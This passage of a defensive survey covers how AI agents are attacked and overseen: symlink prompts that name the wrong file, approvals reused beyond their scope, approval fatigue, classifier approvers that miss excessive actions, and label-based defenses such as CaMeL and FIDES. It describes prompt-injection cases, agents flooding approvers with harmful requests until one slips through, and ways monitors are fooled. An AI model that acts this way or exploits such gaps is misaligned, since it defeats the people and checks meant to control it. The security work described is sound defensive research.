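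The phone itself made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own machine did equally well, except in three cells of the comparison that depended on standing approvals. But no experiment compromised that machine's display, which is the attack a separate phone would prevent. The reasons to use a phone are therefore the threat model and the signature.

Flooding the approver with requests remains a serious weakness. Without limits on requests, an agent that kept sending harmful ones always got an approval eventually. It still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time when requests were limited, because each one that reaches the approver is another chance for a mistake.

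None of these experiments involved people. Kodathala and colleagues chose the simulated approvers' error rates, so the flooding result shows what happens if people err about that often, but not whether they do.

### Prompts that name the wrong file

Trusted rendering has already failed in products that developers use every day. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, describes a flaw in six coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. The flaw involves symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files. A malicious project can contain a link that looks like an ordinary settings file but leads to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. Several assistants gave the harmless-looking name when they asked for permission to edit, but the edit changed the sensitive file. Some made the change before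 the user answered, so the user could only undo it.

The assistants treated every path inside the project as leading to a file inside the project. Wiz recommends that the software follow any link before it shows the prompt, warn the user if the real file is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees.

In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the link's real target, but the approval prompt showed only the link's name, so the person deciding whether to approve never saw the target.

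Google fixed the flaw on May 22, 2026, and Amazon fixed it five days later in version 1.69.0 of its language server. Cursor fixed it in version 3.0. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but not announced fixes when Wiz published its findings. Google, one of the six vendors Wiz compared, owns Wiz (SecurityWeek, *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*).

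Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model. Users must confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code starts work in it, and in this attack they also approve the edit, so on that view they are responsible for the result.

The argument has some merit, because a developer who trusts a project will usually run its code, and that code could do the same damage without a link. But the second confirmation doesn't support it. The user approved an edit to the file shown in the prompt, and Claude Code edited a different one, so the approval fails the second half of the criterion even if the user trusted the folder.

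Claude Code now warns users about such links. Anthropic told Wiz that this warning shipped on February 5, 2026, in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report arrived. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's account.

The same repair works in a web browser, where a page can mislabel its own buttons. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a card that shows the recipient, amount and destination, taken from the form that the browser is about to submit. The browser displays the card outside the web page, where the page can't alter it, and checks the action again just before it runs. In tests on five open models and 24 scenarios, with a program standing in for the user, the card reduced attack success from at least 68% to zero. Agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks.

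### Approved commands with unapproved effects

An approval prompt can name the right command and still leave out what the command will do. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested this on Claude Code with ordinary tasks and no attacker. Wang defined six ways the action that runs can differ from the one a person approved, and ran each scenario 19 or 20 times. The table also shows results with an "approval token", a message authentication code that ties an approval to a person, an agent, a session, a tool, its arguments, a scope and an expiry time.

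| What happened without a new approval | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| An approved test command read a file outside its stated scope | 100% | 100% |
| An approved commit included a file the user hadn't chosen | 45% | 40% |
| A stored rule allowed a command in a later session | 100% | 0% |
| A second agent used the first agent's approval | 94.7% | 0% |
| A different tool did what the approved tool was for | 0% | 0% |
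| An approved command's name led to a different program | 100% | Not tested |
| The description omitted the file that the command touched | 10% | 10% |

A commit saves a set of changes to a project's history, and many projects have hooks, small programs that run automatically before each commit. In the commit test, the user had approved one exact commit command. In 9 of 20 runs, the hook added an edited file that the user had not selected. In 10 others, the model tried a different command, often a narrower one that named a single file, and Claude Code refused it because the text didn't match the approval.

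The token stopped both kinds of reuse by comparing the agent and session in each call with those in the approval. It couldn't stop the hook, because the command, agent and session all matched and the extra change happened after the command had started. It blocked only one commit, in which the model had added a second, harmless command to the approved text.

Wang tested the token mostly by replaying recorded calls. Six live runs gave the same results as the replays for the two kinds of reuse, though the agent didn't finish the user's task after the refusal in any of them. The prototype kept its secret key in a file that the agent might have been able to read, so the token had binding but not secure independence. A real system would have to keep the key where the agent's account can't read it.

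Wang's rates describe one product in situations built to contain a gap, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often the problem occurs in normal work. The rates also depend on Wang's rules about what an approval covers. Under those rules, a stored permission expires with its session, but someone who chooses "always allow" may well want it to apply in later sessions. The commit result doesn't depend on such a rule, because few people who approve a commit expect it to include files they left out.

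To catch such effects before they happen, the approver needs to see more than the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs each command in a sandbox first and reports what changed. In one example, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, and the report showed that the tool also overwrote the project's source code. Half of the reports were 0.9 kilobytes or shorter, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record of what the command did, so an approver can read them. The method should suit file changes well, but it would be harder to use for a bank payment, since a sandbox can't reproduce how the bank's systems will respond.

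### Approval fatigue

All of these designs depend on someone reading the request. People who see many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. In Anthropic's study, paid testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Users also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without review. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't usefully explain how it would affect the user's files.

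The content of approval requests matters as much as their number. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run single actions. A plan is easier to judge because it states the agent's goal. But most approval prompts in production systems show one line with the raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

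An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text leads the agent to copy full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the request is forbidden only because of how the agent made the file.

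| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The effect of organizing them is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best design, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe and they had little else to do. A finance manager who sees one fraudulent invoice a year would probably be less alert.

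*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements among 113 people with no software background. Some approved every action, some relied on a model to review actions, and some wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of what the agent did beyond its task than approving every action did.

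This was because participants mostly declined to decide in advance, choosing "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 by hand. Rules reduce fatigue only if people are willing to write "never", and an employer may have to set those rules for them.

### Automated approvers and what they read

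A language model reviewing approvals doesn't get tired after 50 prompts, but the agent's own description of an action can mislead it. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine vendors 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they read only the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted card. Every model improved with the card.

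In one attack, the user asked the agent to email a report to a manager, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. The agent's description left out the copy but was otherwise accurate. All 15 models approved the request when shown the description and refused it when shown the card. A better model wouldn't have caught the attack from the description, because nothing in it was suspicious.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they read the card, compared with none when they read the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text for the content of emails and files. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models objected to the placeholder. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. The high catch rate doesn't depend on this flaw. It would still be 92% if every attack were counted as a miss when the model's refusal mentioned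 a placeholder.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar restrictions on Claude Code's classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The runtime removes the agent's prose, because the agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes tool output, where injected text usually enters. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, with this classifier as the approver.

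In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's prose and the tool output made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When the classifier read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked others that users had plainly asked for.

Kodathala and colleagues found less harm from the agent's explanation. When the trusted card was shown, removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. That test used short, prepared explanations, whereas a real session contains a long record of the agent's reasoning. Since removing the explanation changed few decisions in one study and helped in the other, there is little reason to leave it in.

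The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and leans toward blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first has flagged and releases what it considers safe. Anthropic published error rates for both in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Excessive actions missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
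| Data theft missed, in 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product usable, since few people would tolerate a tool that blocked one harmless action in 12. It also nearly triples the share of excessive actions that get through, to 17%, though that is only about nine of 52 cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, it treated a user's request to clean up a set of proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls such signals "approval-shaped evidence", and it hasn't found a change to the instructions that fixes the problem without unacceptable trade-offs. This is a failure of binding, because the classifier applies a real approval from the right person to an action that person didn't approve. A signed digest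 prevents this by design, but a classifier has to infer what the user meant.

The later evidence is encouraging but comes mostly from Anthropic or from firms it hired. After Apollo Research attacked the classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so some of that difference may come from the kind of work they did.

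In another test that Anthropic commissioned, no prompt injection succeeded against its models in auto mode. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models with no approver, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because the attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Codex's automated reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. *Shall We Approve?* and Yan report that automated approvers have allowed some harmful or excessive actions.

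Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Claude Code also hands the decision to the user after the classifier refuses three times in a row, or 20 times in a session. Otherwise, an agent could keep rephrasing a request until the classifier agreed.

The classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of consent, so it depends on the runtime to identify them correctly. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every test call when the user's message contained the instruction to make it. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message. In OpenClaw, however, prompts from other agents once entered the conversation as user messages, and an approver that relied on user messages would have trusted them too. Claude Code has a similar problem with subagents, which receive the main agent's instructions as if a user had written them. Anthropic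 addresses this by checking the task when the main agent hands it over, while the runtime can still distinguish it from a user's message.

Removing tool output also hides where the details of an action came from. If the bookkeeper asks the office assistant to pay any invoices that have come in, the request contains no account number. The classifier receives a payment call with an account number, but nothing that shows whether the agent took it from the company's register or from a stranger's email. Including the email would let the stranger try to influence the classifier's decision. The runtime could instead label the number with its source, if it has tracked where the data came from since the email arrived.

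## Deciding by where data came from, outside the model

If the runtime has recorded that an account number came from a stranger's email, ordinary code can block payments to that account without asking a model whether the email looks honest. Several research systems now work this way. Their designers assume that the model will sometimes be deceived, so they leave decisions about protected actions to code that checks the recorded origin of the data.

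### Permission to use a tool and permission for its arguments

The three toolkits whose public code Mellafe Zuvic audited restrict which tools an agent may call (capability gating). By default, they don't check whether a given person may make a given call with those values in that session (per-call authorization). For example, permission to issue refunds doesn't by itself give an agent permission to send €5,000 to an account it read about a minute ago.

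LangChain looks up the function by the name the model wrote, checks the form of the arguments and runs the function. Developers can attach code that observes the call, but that code's return value doesn't stop the call. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then runs it with the model's values. The Stripe Agent Toolkit can limit the kinds of action allowed and what the access key can reach, but within those limits it forwards the amount and the customer as the model wrote them. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may add checks of its own. Mellafe Zuvic treats the missing check as a default that developers should know about, not as a vulnerability in the toolkits, since any developer can add it.

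The repair, ScopeGate, checks the account and the amount, and also denies a call if the policy doesn't mention the tool or if a payment lacks the key that prevents a repeat. It denies the call on any error. ScopeGate stopped all 48 crafted calls in one test. In another, an attacking model learned the reason for each refusal and had 40 turns to adapt, but none of its 29 unauthorized calls got through. The same person wrote the gate and the tests, and the tests are few, but the gate is short enough for a developer to read in full.

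A list of permitted values suits supplier accounts because a company has a limited number of suppliers. But the list doesn't stop an attacker from influencing which permitted value the agent chooses. If an email leads the office assistant to pay one registered supplier for another's invoice, the account passes the check. To catch this, the runtime has to track what influenced the choice.

### Integrity labels

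Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, gives every value a label and updates the labels as programs combine values. An integrity label records how far the system trusts the sources that influenced a value. In the simplest version, I(x) is 1 if only trusted sources influenced x, and 0 otherwise. When a program or a model produces z from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, the result takes the lowest label among them:

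I(z) = min(I(x₁), …, I(xₙ))

Each tool has a policy with a minimum label R_f for the decision to call it and a minimum Rᵢ for each argument aᵢ. The runtime allows the call only if

I(f) ≥ R_f, and I(aᵢ) ≥ Rᵢ for every argument i

where I(f) is the lowest label of anything the model had read when it decided to make the call. An argument that needs no protection has a minimum of 0. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the same rule with the order reversed, so that labels rise as trust falls, and allow more than two levels.

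In the office assistant, the bookkeeper's request has label 1 and the supplier's email has label 0. The model reads both and writes an account number into a payment call, so the number gets the lower label, min(1, 0) = 0. The policy requires 1 for the account, so the firewall refuses the payment or sends it to the finance manager. A forged approval line, an imitation role marker or a perfect copy of the model's reasoning style in the email would not change the result, because the runtime assigned the 0 when the mail tool returned the text, before any model had read it.

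Confidentiality labels work similarly but list who may read a value. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that answers Alex's mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't entitled to them yet, has asked about them. Text based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The assistant therefore can't send its answer to Marco without asking. No attacker is involved here, and the rule prevents an ordinary mistake.

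The integrity rule is too strict to be useful for an ordinary agent. Once the assistant's model has read one email, I(f) is 0 for everything it does afterwards, so the firewall will refuse even a correct payment. The systems below try to let an agent use untrusted data without lowering the label of its decisions.

### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

This approach started with Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, and its answers go into variables that the privileged model can pass on without seeing their contents.

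This leaves a gap that researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the meeting notes and send him a document. Text in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can trick the quarantined model into returning an attacker's address. The plan then runs as written but sends the document to the attacker.

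CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes the gap by labeling the values as well. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information from an email or a file, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
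3. The interpreter records each variable's sources and who may read it, and carries these records over to anything the program derives from the variable.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function written by the operator inspects the arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

The first guarantee is that untrusted data can't add a tool call to the plan, though it can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. The second guarantee concerns the tool calls' arguments and is only as good as the policies.

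*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that corrupt the data an agent extracts instead of giving it instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defense and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without policies. The attacks got past CaMeL because imitation delimiters misled the quarantined model about where one value ended and the next began. Adding policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%, but it fell to zero when CaMeL also tracked implicit flows, in which untrusted data affects a value by deciding which branch of the program runs.

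Implicit flows are hard to track correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that changes a variable only if a secret condition holds. CaMeL raises the variable's label only on the branch that runs. If that branch doesn't change the variable, its value reveals that the condition was false, but CaMeL still treats it as public. Garby and colleagues instead built an interpreter whose tracking rules have a machine-checked proof. The proof covers programs that a model writes while the agent runs. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

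Deciding by where data came from can also fail when agents delegate to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL without policies. The user asked the first agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. That agent got the data from a database agent and asked a notification agent to deliver the summary. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents never exposed it to their planning models, but the first agent pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its plan included a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

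This is trust by format again, because the notification agent assumed that anything in the user's position came from the user. The repair gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for labeled data that the receiving planner can't read. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the repair. The benchmark's attacks evidently rarely exploited the gap, but the job-applicant example shows that an attacker who knows about it can.

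### FIDES hides only the data that would lower the label

CaMeL fixes its plan at the start, which is awkward when the next step depends on what a document contains. FIDES, a Microsoft system from Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual cycle in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. When any part of a result has a lower integrity label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still see the trusted parts of the result.

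The model can then pass a variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it lowers the label of the whole conversation, so the firewall blocks protected actions from then on.

FIDES also accounts for how much information an answer can carry. If the quarantined model can answer only yes or no when asked whether an email requests a meeting, the attacker controls one bit. An operator can decide to let one bit influence the agent's next step, but not a free-text answer. This deliberate exception to the rule still lets the attacker choose the wrong answer.

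The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers direct data flows but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues chose it because a stronger property that also covered such inferences would forbid most useful work after the agent had read anything confidential.

In their tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the basic agent without policy checks carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES without policy checks still carried out 21, since nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and obeying it. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent, after the researchers had inspected the results by hand and removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The difference between the two agents was in how much ordinary work they finished:

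| AgentDojo tasks completed, with no attack | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception. The policies allowed many travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the basic agent lost nothing there. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

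### Context-to-Execution Integrity checks each field

Even a harmless-looking lookup complicates labeling. Suppose the assistant takes a supplier's name from an email and looks up the account number in the company's own register. The number comes from a trusted source, but the name in the email determined which account the assistant looked up. Under the minimum rule, the result gets the label 0, so the assistant can't pay anyone.

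Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, makes the same distinction between where a value's characters came from and what caused the system to select it. The system, CXI for short, allows untrusted text W to influence a protected field X only through a typed release D:

W ↛ X, unless W → D → X

A typed release is a narrow value that trusted code has validated for one field. For a coding agent, the code might take a file path from an error log, check that the file is inside the project, and release the path as the file to edit. That path can't be used to choose a command to run, and the word "approved" in the log can't fill the approval field. Text that the agent only needs to quote is passed along as opaque data. If another agent or a bot reads the quotation later, the quotation is treated as untrusted again.

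CXI checks two more things before a call runs. If another program will interpret an argument, such as a patch or a shell command, CXI requires approval of its exact effect. For a patch, this is the change to each file in a specific version of the project. CXI also requires a single-use permission for the call itself, so that untrusted text can't cause a retry or a second payment. All of these approvals refer to one description of the action, and any later change to the action invalidates them.

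CXI applies when the model proposes an action, whatever planned it, so it could sit behind an ordinary agent or behind CaMeL. It guarantees that no protected field, effect or call goes ahead without authority for that exact action, provided that the policies are correct, the tools are honest and there is no other route to the same effect. It doesn't guarantee that the action is a good idea.

In 192 test cases, a check that looked only at the form of the arguments let an unauthorized value through every time, while CXI never did. In a closer comparison, CXI and three partial designs faced the same 20 attacks. The best partial design, which tracked the origin of each argument, stopped 12. CXI stopped all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions.

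In 400 live coding tasks, CXI let no unauthorized action through, and the agents completed 231 tasks. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the model's output didn't parse, 61 because nothing authorized the effect, and 35 because the authorized change didn't complete the task. Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 episodes on AgentDojo and observed no unauthorized action among those CXI admitted. The agents safely completed 199 of the 720 episodes, but that count spans six defense conditions, so it isn't a completion rate for CXI.

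### Lost usefulness

Enforcing policies can reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. *SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a competing defense, reran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw let 4 attacks through and completed 59 tasks. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their setup, which may have lowered its score, but Garby and colleagues also found that turning on CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

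Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair. In products, an agent without labels usually has to ask a person before every consequential action. A benchmark that lets it act freely in effect gives it unlimited human approval, while the labeled agent gets none. They therefore counted approvals too. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent needed 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding labels cut this to 32.4 with the same tasks completed, and FIDES cut it to 18.8. When nobody was available to approve actions, the basic agent completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%.

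Their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but knows the policies and the label of its own conversation, so it can avoid opening a variable when doing so would block a later step.

This is a good reply for a company that would otherwise show every payment to the finance manager. Fewer prompts also mean less approval fatigue. But the calculation holds only if the manager approves correctly each time and approvals exist only to stop attacks. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels can't catch a model that misunderstands its task, so a company that wants protection from ordinary errors has to keep some prompts.

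Better models should reduce the loss further. Across five models, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their repair generally shrank as the models became more capable. Agents that work through a screen are harder to fit into this design, because what they can do next depends on what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both systems to such agents. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history at every step. A fake cookie banner still led the agent to make a harmful click, because the plan already included clicking on a banner.

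### Writing the policies

Someone has to decide which arguments need protection, which sources count as trusted and what each validator should accept. CaMeL's developers list this as a main limitation. Willison quotes them and adds that he worries about anything that requires end users to think about security policies.

Writing these policies takes considerable work. Santos-Grueiro's cover 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, 85 of them protected, and come with 141 tests. A first audit found 18 mistakes, nine of them serious, including text fields that affected what a program did. The policies were written by an expert who had also designed the system, so an ordinary developer would probably make more mistakes.

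Kolluri and colleagues think that two reusable, general policies are enough for most situations. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and the values in its important arguments are trusted. The second lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Microsoft suggests deriving rules from descriptions that tool servers already publish, for example by always asking the user about tools marked as destructive. This saves work but depends on tool servers publishing honest descriptions.

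CaMeL checks each call just before it runs, so a mistake in a policy can also go unnoticed until a long plan fails at its last step. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before it runs. One of its rules forbids any money transfer in which outside data influenced the recipient or the amount. If a plan could break a rule, the checker produces an example of how, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The check is conservative about loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

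### Instructions that arrive in documents

People often ask an assistant to do whatever a document says. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks are requests of this kind, such as reading a file and making the payments it describes. FIDES blocks most of them, and Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended behavior. In their classification, 43.8% of the banking tasks require the agent to see some data before choosing its next action.

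The runtime gives the label 0 to both a bill the user wants to pay and a thief's imitation of it, because both are outside text. Only the user can say which one they intend to pay. Prudentia therefore lets the agent ask the user to endorse a document, which raises its label to trusted. If a colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user can read and endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

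Endorsement covers everything in the document, which makes it both efficient and dangerous. If the email contains an eleventh task that the user overlooks, the agent may carry it out with full authority. Endorsement seems best suited to short documents that the user has read. For invoices, a typed release is safer, because the company needs only a few values from each one and ordinary code can check them against the company's records.

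### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker may be able to do damage without any forbidden call. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. A paper praises itself as the best work in its field, and the agent gives it a high score. The agent called the right tool and sent the review to the right place. Qu and colleagues define the missing property as

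J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where J is the agent's judgment on a request q about a document d, and δ is added text that shouldn't affect the answer. CaMeL doesn't provide this property, and neither do other systems that control only tool calls. No label could provide it, because the review has to depend on the untrusted paper.

Labels still limit the effects of a bad judgment, though they don't make the score right. They record that outside text influenced the review, so the runtime can require a person to check before it acts on the score.

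CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the tools are not malicious. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. A malicious add-on can do damage while handling an authorized call, and it can put anything in its results. Labels can't prevent that, so a separate control has to restrict what the add-on's code can access.

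### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox runs a program with restricted access to files, other programs and the network. These restrictions apply even when the firewall has wrongly approved a command. Suppose an approved test runner executes harmful code that came with a project. If the sandbox allows access to only the project folder and blocks the network, that code could still damage the project, but it couldn't read the user's passwords or send them anywhere.

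Network limits matter most against data theft, because the thief needs a way to send the data out. According to OpenAI, apps that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox that looks for unexpected communication and asks the user to consent to it. OpenAI's check on outgoing information in ChatGPT also covers the pages that its Atlas browser opens and the searches that its research agent makes.

These limits can fail as well. Qu and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Snyk in which the software didn't enforce the sandbox limits the operator had configured. In one of the coding agents that Li tested, a matching allow rule switched the sandbox off, so a single mistake removed both protections. A sandbox should stay on even when the firewall allows a command.

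A sandbox also can't prevent harm done through a permitted connection. The office assistant has to reach the bank, and network rules can't distinguish a payment to a thief from one to a supplier. A daily limit at the bank restricts that loss, as long as the agent can't raise the limit.

### The invoice assistant, redesigned

The office assistant could combine these measures as follows:

1. The mail tool labels the text of every email as untrusted. The mail server verifies the sender's address where it can, and the runtime stores the result in a separate field.
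2. A planning model reads the bookkeeper's request and the list of tools, but no email. It writes a plan to read the invoices, match them with orders and request payment.
3. A quarantined model without tools reads each invoice and returns an order number, an invoice number and an amount, each in a fixed format.
4. Ordinary code looks for an open order with that number and amount. If it finds one, it takes the account number from the company's register and releases it for the account field of this payment only.
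5. The firewall parses the call once and checks the label of each argument, the payment limit, and whether the company has already paid this invoice.
6. The finance manager sees the account, the amount and the source of each on a page that the agent can't alter, and approves that exact payment.
7. The executor, on a separate machine, holds the bank credentials and accepts only calls from the firewall. The parts that read email have no connection to the bank.

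A thief who emails a new account number now achieves nothing, however official the message looks, because no step copies an account number from an email. A forged approval line fails for the same reason. Even if the thief fools the quarantined model completely, the worst result is a false order number or amount. The code in step 4 rejects it unless it matches a real open order, in which case the money goes to the supplier on that order.

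Some frauds still get through. A registered supplier can bill for goods it never delivered, and every label will be correct. The manager or a check against delivery records has to catch that. A thief who persuades an employee to change the register also defeats the design, because the trusted account numbers come from the register.

The company gives up some convenience. When a supplier really does change banks, the assistant can't act on the email announcing it, so an employee has to phone the supplier on a known number and update the register by hand. Invoices without an order also go to the manager. The first version of the assistant would have handled both cases without human involvement, which also made it easy for an attacker to steal money.

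### What products have adopted

Microsoft has gone furthest in putting the labels into products. In May 2026 it added FIDES, as an experimental feature, to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that developers label the results of their tools and state what each protected tool will accept. The framework carries the labels along with the data and checks them before a tool call runs. By default it also hides untrusted results from the main model and sends questions about them to a quarantined model. If a call breaks a policy, the framework can block it or ask a person.

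GitHub's server for connecting agents to code projects can now label its results if the operator turns the feature on. It marks material from public projects as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. Together with a policy, these labels stop a known attack in which a stranger comments on a public project to ask an agent to post the contents of a private one. But a private project may contain text from outside, such as a customer's bug report that an employee has pasted in, and that text would count as trusted.

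GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for the labels, which users must turn on in a setting. It keeps one label for the whole conversation and enforces policies for some of the tools on GitHub's server, but not yet for other servers. ChatGPT's check on outgoing information also guards the harmful action, but OpenAI doesn't mention labels in its description of the check.

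The weakest part of Microsoft's framework is its default, which treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. OpenClaw also trusted its system events by default, and outsiders' text reached the trusted channel by four paths. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead. Until the default changes, a company that builds an invoice assistant on the framework has to check that every tool that can return outside text is labeled, because one unlabeled mail tool would pass a thief's account number to the firewall as trusted.
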